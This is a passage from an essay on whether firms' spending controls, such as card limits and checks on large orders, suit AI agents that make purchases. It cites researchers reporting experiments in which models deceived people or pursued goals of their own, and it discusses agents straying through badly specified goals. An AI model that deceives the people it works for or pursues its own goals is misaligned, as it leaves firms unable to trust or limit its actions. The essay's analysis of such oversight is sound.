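Losses from AI agents may also be less evenly spread over time than losses from employees. If 1,000 employees each have a 1% chance of losing the firm $500 in a year, and they err independently, the firm loses about $5,000 in a typical year. If 1,000 copies of an agent share a flaw that has a 1% chance of coming to light in a year and costs $500 per copy when it does, the average annual loss is also $5,000, but the firm loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500,000 in the other. A firm would learn very little about that risk from ten years without a loss.

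Rauba and colleagues reply that the theory behind these controls never required a human agent. It applies whenever the delegate has information the principal lacks and pursues different goals. They argue that AI agents now meet both conditions, citing experiments in which models deceived people or pursued goals of their own. Tomašev and colleagues more cautiously say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified goal can also lead an agent away from what its user wanted. For a firm billed for three monitors, whether the cause was a hidden agenda or a badly specified goal affects the remedy more than the need for a limit.

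The contrast between dishonest people and incompetent software is also overstated. Much of the waste in the purchasing record came from people who gained nothing by it, such as buyers who didn't know what a fair price was. Published prices and a second look at large orders help with such mistakes, and should also help when software makes them.

Firms also use low limits, single-use numbers and quick checks of new charges to guard against strangers with stolen card numbers, who owe them no loyalty and can't be dismissed. These controls don't depend on the card user's good sense, so they should work on AI agents too. Generous limits, however, depend on the user's restraint. Some federal cardholders had limits far above what they spent, so their agencies were relying on that restraint. A firm that gives an AI agent an equally generous limit has no comparable record of restraint to rely on.
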